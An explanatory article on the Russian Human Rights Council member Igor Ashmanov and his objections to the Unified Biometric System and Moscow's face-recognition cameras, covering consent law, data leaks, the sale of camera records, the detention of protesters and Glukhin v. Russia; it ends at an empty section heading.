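# Igor Ashmanov on biometrics and facial recognition in Russia

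## Who is Igor Ashmanov, and which systems does he object to?

Igor Ashmanov (born 1962) is a Russian software entrepreneur and a member of the Presidential Council for Civil Society and Human Rights (the Human Rights Council), which advises the Russian president. He heads Ashmanov & Partners, an internet marketing and software company, and Kribrum, which makes software for monitoring social networks. He is known as a critic of biometrics, which are measurements of the body, such as a face image or voice sample, used to identify people. The Russian dispute over biometrics is largely about two systems. The Unified Biometric System is a central state database of faces and voices, which banks have supplied with their clients' data. Moscow's camera network covers the streets and the metro, and many of its cameras feed facial recognition software.

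### Career

Ashmanov studied abstract algebra at Moscow State University and began work in the artificial intelligence department of the Dorodnitsyn Computing Centre, where he developed a program that held conversations in ordinary language. In 1987 he joined the team behind ORFO, a Russian spell checker. Most of its developers, including the team leader, left for the United States in 1991. Ashmanov stayed and took over the project, and in 1994 Microsoft chose ORFO for the Russian edition of Office.

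He then co-founded MediaLingua, a publisher of electronic dictionaries, and in 1999 moved to Rambler, a large Russian web portal with its own search engine. He directed software development there, became chief operating officer in 2001 and left the same year to found Ashmanov & Partners. The new company was among the first in Russia to sell search engine optimisation, which helps websites appear high in search results. It also wrote a spam filter, which the security company Kaspersky Lab bought in 2005, and moved its artificial intelligence research into a subsidiary, Nanosemantics, which builds chatbots.

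Ashmanov & Partners and InfoWatch, a data-security company, set up Kribrum in 2010. Its software collects what people write on social networks and analyses it automatically. Large companies paid to use it to track what the public wrote about their brands. *Igor Stanislavovich ASHMANOV*, an entry in OpenSanctions, a database that compiles sanctions lists, identifies him as president of Kribrum, chief executive of Ashmanov & Partners and a member of the Council. It also records that Kribrum received a state grant in 2022 and that he represented Vladimir Putin in the 2018 election campaign.

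Накануне.RU's *Ашманов* (2026), part of an interview on a Russian news site, introduces him as a specialist in artificial intelligence. But most of the work described above deals with text, so he speaks about face recognition as a practitioner from a related field. He knows first-hand how a company gathers data about people on a large scale, because that is Kribrum's business.

### The Human Rights Council

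The Council dates from 2004. Kremlin.ru's *Meeting of the Council for Civil Society and Human Rights* (2018) defines it as a consultative body that assists the president in exercising his constitutional authority to protect rights and freedoms. Its members can hold hearings, make recommendations and raise matters with the president when he meets them, but they cannot issue rules, halt a programme or overrule a ministry. The president appoints and removes them by decree.

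Ashmanov appears to have joined the Council in November 2020, when a decree dated the 16th changed its membership. Two months earlier he had spoken at a round table the Council organised. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2020), an account of that event, introduces him only as the head of his company.

Ashmanov raises digital issues on the Council. At one of its December meetings with Putin, he complained that regulation of artificial intelligence was still lacking. Putin was sympathetic but committed the government to nothing. According to TASS's *AI is double-edged sword*, he said it was becoming evident that something should be done, but "no one knows exactly what to do". Putin added that Russians would lose everything they care about if they gave up tools such as big data, or if they used them thoughtlessly.

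The Council's chair, Valery Fadeyev, has raised similar concerns to Ashmanov's. In June 2026 he said that digital technology and artificial intelligence were coming into conflict with some articles of the Russian constitution, and called for a public discussion, according to *Глава СПЧ Фадеев* (2026), a report by the legal news agency РАПСИ.

The Council that Ashmanov joined was already losing its independent members. In October 2019 Putin replaced its chair, Mikhail Fedotov, with Fadeyev, a former state television host. Meduza's *Putin appoints Kremlin-friendly chair and gives independent professionals the boot* (2019) reports that the political scientist Ekaterina Schulmann and the human rights lawyer Pavel Chikov lost their seats at the same time. In a larger purge in November 2022, Putin removed ten members, including Igor Kalyapin, founder of the Crew Against Torture, and Alexander Verkhovsky,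 director of the Sova Center, a research group. Meduza's *Putin expels human rights activists from Council for Human Rights* (2022) describes several of the replacements as pro-Kremlin politicians and propagandists. In December 2025 four people joined and five came off the list, one of whom had died. By then the Council had around 60 members and its views were increasingly pro-Kremlin, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Adds War Supporters to Russia’s Human Rights Council* (2025).

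Ashmanov kept his seat on the Council throughout. Putin's 2024 election website still listed him as a member, and he was not among the five who left in 2025. He therefore criticizes state technology as someone the president chose and has kept on. This gets him a hearing that outside critics do not get, but he has no power to stop anything. The journalist Maksim Shevchenko, a member from 2012 to 2018, later could not remember any specific action the Council had taken to protect human rights.

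### How face recognition works

Facial recognition software finds the face in an image and computes a biometric template, a string of numbers that describes the face. Two photographs of one person never give exactly the same numbers, because the light, the angle and the face itself change, so the software cannot look for an exact copy as it would with a password. Instead, it scores how close the new template is to a stored one and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold the operator has set.

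Voice recognition follows the same steps, with a recording instead of an image. Meduza's *Russia's biometric school security plan promises safety but risks students' personal data* describes a plan for face-recognition entry to schools that also relies on comparing a face with stored samples at a preset level of accuracy. The Bank of Russia's guidance on security threats, *Методические рекомендации по нейтрализации банками угроз безопасности*, covers every step from collecting biometrics to passing on how closely two samples match.

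The result is a matter of degree, so the choice of threshold affects which mistakes the system makes. In an invented example, the threshold is 80 out of 100. A client in good light scores 93 against their own stored template and is accepted. The same client in a scarf scores 74 and is rejected. A stranger who looks like the client scores 82 and is accepted. Raising the threshold to 85 would keep the stranger out, but it would also reject more genuine clients. Adjusting the threshold can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, but it can't eliminate both.

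How much an error matters depends on the task. Verification compares a person who has said who they are with one stored record, as when a bank confirms a client's identity. Identification searches for one face among many stored records, as when street cameras are used to identify passers-by. These people have not said who they are, and most do not know that a search is going on.

In a hypothetical example, a camera network scans a million faces a day and compares each with a list of wanted people. Its false-match rate is one in 100,000, meaning that for every 100,000 scanned people who are not on the list, the software wrongly reports one as being on it. The network therefore raises about ten false alarms a day, or some 3,650 a year. If two people who are on the list also walk past one day and the system spots both, the police receive twelve alarms that day, ten of them false. Five in six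 alarms are then wrong, even though the software has misjudged only a tiny share of the faces.

The number of false alarms also depends on the length of the list. If one comparison in 100 million gives a false match, a list of 1,000 people produces the rate of one in 100,000 used above. With 10,000 people on the list, the same software would raise about a hundred false alarms a day.

The same false-match rate of one in 100,000 can be too high for a city but work well for a bank's verification system, where a false match does harm only when someone tries to pass for someone else. If 100 impostors a day present their own faces to the bank's system, one gets through roughly every 1,000 days. This rate does not measure the risk from a thief who uses a forged image of the client.

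### The Unified Biometric System

The Russian authorities created the Unified Biometric System in 2018 so that banks could confirm clients' identities remotely. According to Human Rights Watch, the Ministry of Digital Development and the central bank supervised it, and the state-owned telecoms company Rostelecom operated it, as it still did in early 2022. Banks had to submit face images and voice samples from clients who agreed, and any authorised bank could then check a person against the database. From 2020, government service centres could also add people. The database became a state system on 30 December 2021, which gave the government control over access.

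The database held 216,000 entries at the end of 2021, about 0.3 per cent of the 70 million the government wanted by 2024. Human Rights Watch's *The Russian Government’s Advance on Biometric Data* (2022) reported that in July 2022 legislators required banks to hand over the biometrics they already held, without asking clients for consent. Law 572-FZ has governed the system since December 2022.

Several later figures suggest how far it has grown, although none of them counts entries in the database. Riddle Russia's *Biometrics as a Kremlin tool* reports that about 70 million Russians had given biometrics to various organisations, mostly banks, around the end of 2022. Sberbank alone had collected 36 million face samples and did not pass on about 6 million of them, because some were of poor quality and some clients objected, according to X-Compliance's *Сбербанк не передал в госсистему 6 млн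 образцов биометрических данных*. If the bank transferred all the rest, it added some 30 million faces. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko gave the most recent figure in June 2026, saying that biometrics had been used to provide 50 million services in the first quarter of the year, as Захарова reported in *Григоренко назвал биометрию удобнее паролей*.

The system has also expanded beyond banking, and in 2025 people could use it to pay in shops, travel on public transport, open a business remotely and check in to a hotel without a passport, according to *An AI assistant appears in the State Services Biometrics mobile application* (2025), from Tatarstan's Ministry of Digital Development. The ministry says that enrolment is voluntary and that the system encrypts samples and stores them apart from other personal data.

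### Moscow's cameras

Moscow's city government runs the camera network, and the police have access to its footage. In May 2019 the network already had more than 160,000 cameras in the streets and the metro, and the city was about to add face recognition software, according to *Moscow to Weave AI Face Recognition into Its Urban Surveillance Net* (Bendett, 2019). Human Rights Watch reported that Russian authorities had been using face recognition cameras in public places since at least 2017, including to identify protesters. In August 2021 the city invited bids to upgrade the system that gives the police access to its facial images and video, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2021).

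By July 2024 Moscow had around 230,000 cameras, over 40 per cent more than in 2019, and Russia as a whole had more than a million. These figures come from the Ministry of Digital Development, via the news site Eurasianet and *Surveillance of the population*, a chapter by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). One third of the cameras were connected to face recognition, but it is unclear from the wording whether this means a third of Moscow's cameras (about 77,000) or a third of the country's (well over 300,000).

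The metro also has Face Pay, which since October 2021 has let passengers link a photograph to their bank and metro cards and pay by looking at a camera. Its users have chosen to enrol, unlike people who walk past a street camera.

### The three objections

Ashmanov objects to leaks, abuse and lack of consent. According to the summary beneath the headline of Накануне.RU's *Игорь Ашманов* (2026), a July interview, personal data leak en masse and nobody answers for it. His example of abuse at the 2020 round table was an experiment in schools in Perm, a city near the Urals, where companies had put up cameras and tracking systems everywhere "under the pretext", in the words of Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, of preventing school shootings. He wanted people to have a right to stop using digital technology altogether, which goes further than requiring their signature on a consent form,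 and complained that "without a smartphone, we literally become stripped of our rights".

Neither the Unified Biometric System nor Moscow's cameras appear in the round-table account, and the line about leaks concerns personal data in general. Applying his objections to the two systems is therefore an inference, but a small one, because a face image in a state database is also personal data and a street camera can track people much as a school corridor camera does.

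## Why object to giving face and voice data to banks and a state database?

Critics of the Unified Biometric System argue that people can't replace their faces if the data leaks, and that many people in the system never agreed to be included. In recorded statements from before 2022, Ashmanov demanded a broader right to refuse digital technology in general.

### Ashmanov's right to refuse

Ashmanov described the right he demanded at the September 2020 round table as a way to protect a person's "digital identity". He also said that schoolchildren need personal space and that the tracking systems in Perm "violate a whole list of human rights", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

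He explained his fears more fully in late October 2020, at a Council conference on human rights during the pandemic. Muscovites had complained en masse about digital monitoring and unreasonable fines under quarantine. Fadeyev admitted to many mistakes but thought the authorities had dealt with them efficiently. The BEARR Trust's *HRC warns of risk of digital discrimination* (2020) quotes Ashmanov as saying that government bodies were "enthusiastically digitalising everything and everyone", and that the government had many "evangelists" of total digitalisation. He expected that once officials could track what people do, they would start to grade them, and Russia would end up with "social ratings" and a "hellish dystopia". To prevent this he wanted a digital code, a body of law protecting privacy, online identity and the right to stay out of the digital sphere.

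In the account of this conference, Ashmanov does not mention banks or the Unified Biometric System either. Other people made the detailed arguments about leaks and consent in these years.

The Council soon adopted similar ideas. On 1 February 2021 the Kremlin published an order from Putin that the government consider, by August, a Council concept for protecting human rights in the digital space. The Council said the concept could lead to a digital code (TASS, 2021) and would strengthen Russia's "digital sovereignty" and protect its economic interests. In late 2021 a Council report went further, concluding that citizens may refuse to deal with the state electronically without giving a reason. Ashmanov had been a member for about a year by then, but the conclusion was the Council's and not a statement of his own.

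The idea also had supporters who were not known as Kremlin loyalists. Fedotov, Naumov and colleagues (2024) quote the Council's report with approval in *Право на отказ от цифровых технологий*. Fedotov chaired the Council until Putin replaced him in 2019, and Naumov is a lawyer who spoke at the same round table as Ashmanov. They and their colleagues argue that ordinary people cannot tell whether a new technology is reliable or what risks it carries, so the state should win their trust by leaving them a choice. In autumn 2023 they put practical cases to more than 200 people at a conference on media law. On most questions, respondents preferred the answer that let people refuse the technology, though the paper acknowledges that the sample was not representative.

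Since September 2024, Russian law has granted one such right by requiring schools and universities to teach any student without e-learning if the student asks in writing.

### What a leak would cost

People can change a leaked password the same day, but they can't change their face, and a voice is almost as hard to change. In her dissertation, *Административно-правовая защита биометрических персональных данных*, Karpushina (2026) concludes that a biometric trait becomes useless for identification once it is exposed. The dissertation comes from a law institute run by the Interior Ministry, so this worry is not limited to opponents of the state.

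Her conclusion is too strong, however. Most people's faces are already public, because they post photographs of themselves and go out with their faces uncovered. A well-designed bank system checks that a living person is in front of the camera before comparing templates, so it doesn't depend on the face being secret. A stolen image is dangerous if a thief can turn it into a forgery that passes both checks.

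Some participants at a banking forum in Sochi in September 2021 warned that the database might not withstand new methods of faking photographs, video and voices, and that within a year or two hackers would probably be able to steal anyone's identity, according to bne IntelliNews' *Security of Russia's biometric data system questioned* (2021). The central bank insisted that the system was secure. Those two years have long passed, and Russian banks still use biometrics. But forgery is a risk even without a leak, because a forger can start from a photograph on a social network.

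A breach of the database would help forgers by giving them clear, standardised images of millions of people whose identity a bank had already checked. It would also give them recordings of those people's voices, which most people have published far less than photos of their faces.

Critics add that a central database makes a single breach far worse. According to Human Rights Watch (2022), the government answered that one database would make banking more convenient and save each bank the cost of running its own. One database is also easier to guard well than many.

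An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Ten banks each hold the biometrics of 7 million people, and each has a 2 per cent chance of a breach in any year. On average, 1.4 million people a year have their data stolen. If all 70 million records move to one database with the same 2 per cent chance, the average stays at 1.4 million, but a single breach exposes everyone. Better security might cut the chance to 0.5 per cent and the average to 350,000 a year, but a breach would still expose ten times as many people as a breach at one bank. Whether centralising the data is worthwhile depends on how much people fear a rare catastrophe compared with frequent smaller losses.

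The trade also works only if the banks delete their own copies. Otherwise, the central store adds its 350,000 to the existing 1.4 million. The bill that parliament passed in July 2022 required banks to duplicate their biometrics in the state system, according to Biometric Update's *Russian pols OK bill to make banks share client biometrics with government*, which suggests that the banks keep their own copies.

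### What has leaked so far

Leaks of ordinary personal data are common in Russia. In 2019 Sberbank, the country's largest bank, admitted that an employee had stolen and sold records of credit card customers. In March 2022 the delivery service Yandex Food admitted that customers' phone numbers and order details had leaked, and also blamed an employee. These cases show that large Russian companies with competent engineers lose data, though they are not evidence that anyone has stolen face or voice data.

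The closest case to a biometric leak came in March 2023, when a Telegram channel claimed that a hacker had broken into a database run by Voskhod, a state research institute that handles the biometric data in Russian passports. Biometric Update's *Russia investigates claims of biometric data leak* cites a report by the Russian media company RBC that the hacker may have reached tens of per cent of a passport database kept since 2006. The authorities found signs of unauthorised access but said that the passport records were safe. The Ministry of Digital Development and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, investigated, and the ministry said it had so far found no evidence of leaked data.

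None of these incidents involved the Unified Biometric System. This does not prove that the system has never been breached, but it means the leak argument depends on the harm a breach would do and on how poorly other Russian organisations have guarded their data. The July 2022 bill at least addressed the risk that a breach would stay secret. It required a report within a day of discovering a leak and a public account of the response within three days.

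Officials say that the database encrypts biometric samples and stores them separately from other personal data. A thief who copies encrypted files without the key can't use them, and a face without a name is less useful to a fraudster. But encryption protects less well against employees whose work gives them access to the data, and employees were to blame at both Sberbank and Yandex Food. Separate storage also protects faces less well than account numbers, because a thief can use recognition software to match a nameless face with a named photograph elsewhere.

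Senior officials have made bolder claims. In October 2026 Zulfiya Kakhrumanova, a deputy chair of the central bank, called biometrics the most secure method of identification and said the future belonged to it, according to РИА Новости's *За биометрией будущее* (2026). Four months earlier Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko had said that a face cannot be lost or forged, and that fraudsters cannot steal it the way they try to steal passwords, Захарова reported.

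Grigorenko has a point about passwords, because a fraudster can talk a client into reading out a password or a texted code over the phone but can't get the client's face that way. Biometrics is probably safer against this very common kind of fraud. The claim that a face cannot be forged is much harder to defend, since forgery was exactly what worried the specialists in Sochi. A client defrauded with a forged face also can't replace their face the way they could change a stolen password.

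### From asking clients to letting them object

Critics say the state should not hold people's faces and voices without their consent, even if the database is perfectly secure.

A 2017 law weakened that principle by giving the police access to biometric data without the person's consent, and both the police and the intelligence services can access the database that opened in 2018, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Banks to Share Clients’ Biometric Data With the State* (2022). Clients who gave a face image to open an account from home were therefore also giving the police access to it, whether or not the bank told them.

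Banks still had to ask customers before enrolling them, but it was doubtful how well they asked. In 2019 the central bank advised banks to tell customers about their biometric registration "immediately after" completing it, according to Biometric Update's *Russian banks advised to inform customers of biometric data collection*. This may only have meant confirming the registration to someone who had already agreed, but it was still odd advice for a system whose legitimacy depended on people knowing what they were signing.

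Few people enrolled, and by 2022 the government was looking for another way to fill the database. Commercial banks had collected biometrics from millions of clients for their own use, and in May the authorities told at least four large state-owned banks to hand over the data. At first the transfer still required clients' permission, and the office of Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister, said the government was drafting a decree on how to obtain it. Most clients did not want to give it, according to Human Rights Watch.

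In July parliament passed the law that removed this obstacle for state agencies and banks, starting in March 2023. Human Rights Watch also reported that the central bank was planning to require biometric authentication for clients opening accounts or applying for loans through mobile apps, which would have pushed more people to enrol.

In August, the Ministry of Digital Development tried to calm the public by saying that nobody would collect biometrics without a citizen's consent and that surveillance cameras would not be a source, according to IAPP's *Russia clarifies bank biometric data order* (2022). PLUSworld's *Mintsifra* explained that people could enrol through a bank or, from 30 September, through a mobile application.

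The ministry's assurance that collection was voluntary could be true, but it did not address the transfer of data, which was the subject of the July law. A client who willingly let Sberbank record their face to use its services had not, by doing so, agreed that the bank could pass the recording to the state.

Law 572-FZ, passed in December 2022 before the transfer duty took effect, gave people a right to refuse. They can have their template deleted free of charge through the state services website or in person at a government service centre. According to Ateo Digital's *How to opt out of biometrics*, refusing does not affect ordinary government services, bank accounts or medical care, but it rules out remote biometric identification, including payment by face. This is a real protection, close to what Ashmanov had asked for in 2020. But it puts the burden on citizens, who stay in the database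 unless they find out about it and act.

### Six million missing faces

Sberbank had collected 36 million face samples and 28 million voice recordings. It had not transferred about 6 million of the face samples to the state database. Oleg Evseev, who runs the bank's biometrics division, said this was because some samples were of poor quality, some clients had withdrawn their consent at the bank, and others had prohibited the use of their biometrics through a government service centre.

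In X-Compliance's account, Evseev did not say how many samples fell under each reason, so the figure cannot be read as 6 million refusals. It does show that objecting worked for some people. Evseev's description of the objectors is more damaging to the official position. He said that clients would at some point discover that Sberbank had their biometrics and would not want the data to exist at all. If people were surprised to learn that their bank had this data, they had not meaningfully consented to that, let alone to a transfer.

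If Sberbank transferred all the samples it did not hold back, it added about 140 times as many faces as the database had gained in more than three years of voluntary enrolment. Some of the difference arose because enrolling took time and offered little in return, so people who did not enrol were not necessarily opposed. But 30 million people would probably not have agreed if the bank had had to ask each of them.

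Officials still call the system voluntary, and Grigorenko described it as absolutely voluntary in June 2026. This is untrue for foreigners who want a Russian mobile number. Since January 2025 they have had to submit biometrics to get a SIM card, and more than 200,000 registered for this purpose that year, according to Biometric Update's *Russia’s Unified Biometric System registering more foreign citizens*. In October 2024 the authorities were also planning to take biometrics from convicts without their consent. The description is fairer for Russian citizens, if "voluntary" means that they are allowed to leave the system.

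### The patriarch's letter

Religious and political figures opposed the database, as did human rights organisations. Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church and a firm supporter of Putin, objected in a letter in 2022. The Church held that citizens have an "unconditional right" to refuse, according to Biometric Update's *Russia wants to collect biometric data of convicts without their consent*. Some members of parliament were among the critics who spoke of a "digital concentration camp", according to Riddle Russia.

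Orthodox believers had won a similar campaign before. In the early 2000s, clergy, monks and laypeople campaigned against personal taxpayer numbers, which some of them feared were the seal of the Antichrist. In 2006 the state changed the tax code so that people not in business could leave the number off their tax returns. Fedotov and colleagues regard this as Russia's first legal step towards a right to refuse digital technology.

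In 2020 Ashmanov gave secular reasons about privacy, discrimination and ratings, rather than religious ones about the Antichrist. But he and the Church wanted much the same thing, and both asked for it as supporters of the president. It was easier for an official to dismiss Human Rights Watch as foreign and hostile than to dismiss the patriarch that way, or Ashmanov, who had represented Putin in an election campaign.

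### Should consent go altogether?

The debate has since moved to whether Russian law should rely on consent at all. The head of Roskomnadzor, the agency that regulates personal data and the media, has proposed dropping consent for personal data. In autumn 2025 the agency suggested standards for how companies in each industry may process such data. By June 2026 this debate had lasted more than a year, according to CNews' *Согласие с альтернативой* (2026).

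The proposal concerns personal data in general, and biometrics has had its own, stricter rules. There is also a good case for the proposal: a standard that forbids companies to collect more data than they need could protect people better than signed consent. People sign consent forms without reading them, often because they cannot get the service otherwise, and the surprise of Sberbank's clients suggests that this happens with biometric forms too.

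But a standard protects people only as well as the agency that writes and enforces it, and here the state also wants the data. In 2020 Ashmanov was similarly dissatisfied with how little choice people have, but he demanded the opposite solution, that people be able to refuse and still live normally. Industry standards without consent would give them no chance to refuse, unless the law kept a separate right to do so.

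## What is the case against cameras that recognise faces?

Ashmanov's documented complaint about cameras, from September 2020, concerns schools in Perm. The evidence that people abuse Moscow's street and metro cameras comes from others, mainly activists, lawyers and the European Court of Human Rights.

### Watching pupils

Ashmanov complained, in part, that the companies behind the Perm experiment were collecting personal data on a mass scale. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's account does not mention whether the cameras recognised faces, or explain why he thought pupils need personal space. One possible reason is that children have to attend school, so they can't avoid its cameras the way an adult can avoid a shop's. They also need room to quarrel and make mistakes without leaving a permanent record.

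Face recognition is also poorly suited to preventing school shootings, which was the stated aim in Perm. If the attacker is a pupil, the software will correctly identify them as someone who belongs in the building. NtechLab, a Russian face recognition company, tested a more direct system in several schools. It looks for people carrying weapons and alerts a guard, and if the school does not react in time, it locks the doors and informs the police. Experts quoted by the online magazine The Village doubted that cameras could spot small weapons, and attackers seldom carry weapons openly. But a school can look for weapons without recording who each pupil is.

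A much larger 2020 project, "Orwell", did involve tracking. IAPP's *Russian schools to install facial recognition technology* describes a plan for software in more than 43,000 schools to follow pupils' movements and pick out outsiders. Schools would store the data locally and add nobody to the database without consent. These safeguards meet part of Ashmanov's complaint, but it is hard to see how the consent rule would work, since the software would flag any pupil missing from the database as an outsider. The plan also allowed for monitoring attendance and teachers' working hours, which have nothing to do with attacks.

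Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko later announced a bill on biometric entry to schools. According to Meduza, the aim is to stop intruders who use lost or stolen passes. Face recognition suits this narrower purpose well, and a camera at the door doesn't have to track pupils around the building. The state would run the system, so Ashmanov's complaint about commercial companies would not apply, though his point about personal space still might. Officials in Grozny, the capital of Chechnya, want to go further. Privacy International's *Grozny Plans to Introduce Facial Recognition and Unified School Monitoring System* describes a plan to add face recognition to existing cameras, which also cover hallways and school grounds, and to connect 60 schools to one platform. The system would track staff attendance and reduce the need for roll calls.

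Ashmanov does not mention Moscow's cameras in his recorded remarks from 2020. His October warning about "social ratings" came closest, but it was about digitalisation in general.

### Camera records for 16,000 roubles

Insiders can abuse the cameras by selling what they record. In 2020 Roskomsvoboda, a Russian digital rights group, investigated whether this was happening in Moscow. Anna Kuznetsova, a 20-year-old volunteer, answered one of several advertisements on the messaging app Telegram, paid 16,000 roubles (about $200) and sent a photograph of herself. Two days later she received 79 pictures of herself from the previous month, with times and addresses. The journalist Umberto Bacchi reported that the recurring locations revealed her home, her workplace and her daily habits.

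The seller did not ask what she wanted the records for, so a stalker or a violent former partner could have bought them just as easily. This would not have been possible with ordinary cameras, because nobody could search a month of footage from 100,000 of them by eye for $200.

Moscow's Department of Information Technologies, which manages the cameras, replied that illegal access was rare and that it sent such cases for investigation. The authorities investigated two police officers for abuse of office and violation of privacy. One purchase can't establish how common the trade was, but several sellers were advertising, so it was probably not the work of a single corrupt officer. The department also argued that its recordings contained only images and no personal data. This is a weak defence, because someone had used those images to compile a record of Kuznetsova's movements over a month.

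Biometric Update's *Researchers spotlight Russia’s opaque facial recognition surveillance system* reports that no Russian law explicitly regulates face recognition. Researchers argue that this contributes to police abuse of the database and to a black market in data, according to the article. Stricter rules and a log of every search would make it harder for officers to sell records, but would help less when the officers' superiors had ordered the search.

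### Searching for protesters

Officials can also use a crime-fighting system against political opponents. ICT.Moscow's *Face Recognition in the City Video Surveillance System* describes software that alerts the police when a passer-by's face matches that of a wanted person. But Moscow, which then had about 160,000 cameras, also ordered 260 million roubles' worth of face recognition technology to monitor protests and other mass gatherings, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow to Deploy Facial-Recognition Tech at Rallies*.

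In *The stalker state* (2023), OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political persecution and gives its victims legal help, reported at least 595 cases in which the authorities had used face recognition against dissenters. In 141 of them, police detained people "preventively" on public holidays and other sensitive days because they might protest, even if no protest was planned.

OVD-Info did not explain there how it reached 595, but it described its methods in an earlier report, *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), which drew on case files, court rulings and detainees' testimony. In 2021 OVD-Info recorded at least 454 detentions after protests had ended, 363 of them following rallies on 21 April for the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. In 2018 it had counted 219, mostly isolated cases.

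Police seldom write down that they have used face recognition, so OVD-Info often had to infer it. Some case files gave a percentage for how closely two images matched, or named PARSIV, the city's software for analysing video. One police report put the match for the activist Dmitry Ivanov at 77.87 per cent, although he was wearing a medical mask. Some officers told detainees how they had found them. OVD-Info found explicit references to face recognition in only six first-instance rulings on protest offences in 2021.

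The count may include well-known activists who were detained late because police recognised them on video without any software. But OVD-Info learns only about people who contact it or whose files it can see, and the police leave most searches unrecorded, so the true number is probably higher than 595.

Most protesters were never detained. About 6,000 people attended the April rally in Moscow, according to official figures, which often understate turnout. Surveillance experts told The Moscow Times (2023) that the authorities keep such arrests unpredictable to spread fear. They also said the system had been more effective at finding anti-war activists and draft dodgers than at fighting crime, but the newspaper gives no figures for this comparison.

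### Glukhin v. Russia

The best-documented case is Nikolay Glukhin's. In August 2019 he travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel. The pictures did not include Glukhin's name, but the police identified him in less than two days and arrested him in the metro a week after the journey. Glukhin said officers told him that the metro's cameras had recognised him.

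A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283). Russian law lets people demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the court decided that the cardboard figure was one.

Glukhin took the case to Strasbourg and won unanimously in July 2023. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights first had to decide whether the police had used face recognition at all, since no document recorded it. The judges concluded that the police had, because nothing else explained how they had identified him so fast. Russian law did not require the police to keep a record that Glukhin could have used as proof. The government had not denied using face recognition, and it defended the arrest by citing a decree on metro cameras that detect and identify "target persons". The Court's inference is reasonable, but the judgment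 does not fully corroborate OVD-Info's findings, because the Court relied partly on OVD-Info's own research.

The judges accepted that the police had some basis in Russian law, but strongly doubted that the law was good enough. It allowed the police to process biometrics when investigating any offence, however minor, and set no limits on whom they could target. The government could not point to any procedure for authorising or supervising searches.

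The case depended on whether the search was necessary. The Court held that face recognition is so intrusive that it needs a strong justification, and that live recognition, which the police had used to find Glukhin in the metro, needs the strongest. The data also revealed his political opinions, which the Convention protects more strictly. But the offence was minor, and nobody had claimed that he blocked traffic, damaged property or endangered anyone. The Court found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression and awarded him €9,800 in damages, plus costs. It added that using the technology on peaceful protesters could deter others from protesting.

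The Court expressly declined to rule on whether police may use face recognition in general, and it accepted that fighting organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification.

The ruling has had little effect in Russia, which left the Convention in September 2022 and refuses to carry out the Court's judgments even on events before it left. By the end of 2022, detainees had filed 18 lawsuits in Russian courts over preventive detentions with help from OVD-Info. In every case OVD-Info knew of, the court of first instance refused to find the detention unlawful.

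### What the arrest figures show

The authorities defend the cameras as a way to catch criminals and keep the public safe. The city government's *Moscow has one of the world's largest CCTV systems with face recognition* explains that the software checks faces against police databases in real time and can help retrace a suspect's movements. In 2020 the authorities also gave public safety as the reason for installing such cameras in ten pilot cities, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Expands Facial Recognition Despite Privacy Concerns* (2020).

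Police figures support part of this defence. According to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Police Detain Hundreds in 2 Years With Facial Recognition* (2019), the police had caught 90 people by June 2019 in a test of 1,000 courtyard cameras that began in August 2017, and were catching up to ten criminals a month in the metro. Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities counted 221 wanted suspects detected in the metro in July 2021 alone. The system does find people, and it seems to have found far more as it grew.

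The courtyard result is modest, however. If all 1,000 cameras ran for the whole period, the police made arrests at a rate of about one per camera every 20 years. The figures also leave out how serious the offences were, how many suspects the police would have caught anyway and how many innocent people they stopped because of false matches. A count of arrests cannot show that the cameras have prevented a terrorist attack, though they may have deterred some attackers without anyone knowing.

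In some of the preventive cases, the police admitted putting people on the wanted list because of earlier protest offences or for "discrediting" the armed forces. If the official figures include such people, some of the reported successes against crime are detentions of dissenters. Glukhin was not on any wanted list, by the government's own account.

Many Muscovites accepted the official argument. In August 2020 about half of the city's residents approved of the technology, according to a poll by the independent Levada Centre that Bacchi cites. But the poll was taken before the police began detaining Moscow protesters in large numbers days or weeks after a rally.

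### Companies, officials or the state?

Roskomsvoboda makes all three of Ashmanov's objections directly against the cameras. Its *Campaign against facial recognition* argues that people never consented, that insiders sell access or spy on relatives and friends, and that data constantly leak in Russia. It accepts that finding missing children and fighting terrorism are legitimate goals, but asks for public oversight, heavier penalties for leaks and abuse, and a moratorium on using the technology on people who have committed no offence and have not agreed to it.

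The consent argument is weaker in law than the campaign suggests. Russian law requires written consent for processing biometrics but makes exceptions for purposes such as security, transport safety and the administration of justice. Human Rights Watch's *Russian Activist Fights Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) describes the lawsuit that the activist Alyona Popova brought against Moscow in October 2019 over the lack of consent. The following March, a Moscow court dismissed a domestic complaint, ruling that the system did not violate citizens' privacy. The argument is stronger morally, because people can refuse to be filmed by street cameras only by staying off the street.

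The campaign differs from Ashmanov most in its distrust of the state. Roskomsvoboda says it does not trust the state and its officials enough to give them total control, and it fears that people who know they are being watched will stop protesting. Ashmanov's recorded remarks from 2020 do not mention protesters or the police.

Ashmanov blamed companies for the cameras in Perm, although someone in authority had presumably let them into the schools. A month later, according to the BEARR Trust, he blamed officials for being too enthusiastic, not for wanting to control people. Two short accounts of his remarks are limited evidence, but he doesn't blame the state itself in either. He wanted the state to solve the problem by adopting a digital code, which the same government would write and enforce.

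## Did Ashmanov's position change after 2022?

Ashmanov's known statements do not show that his position changed, but there are too few to be sure. Only one from after February 2022 deals with personal data, an interview that was on Накануне.RU in July 2026. He may have said more elsewhere, so the lack of other known statements does not mean he stopped talking about the Unified Biometric System, Moscow's cameras or Law 572-FZ.

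There was more to object to by then, since banks no longer had to ask clients before passing on their biometrics. Захарова reported that by June 2026 Russians could use their faces for about 20 services, and that passengers on Aeroflot's shuttle flights between Moscow and St Petersburg could check in and board that way in a trial due to last until April 2027. According to OVD-Info, the authorities also use face recognition to find people for military mobilisation.

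### The 2020 remarks and the later interview

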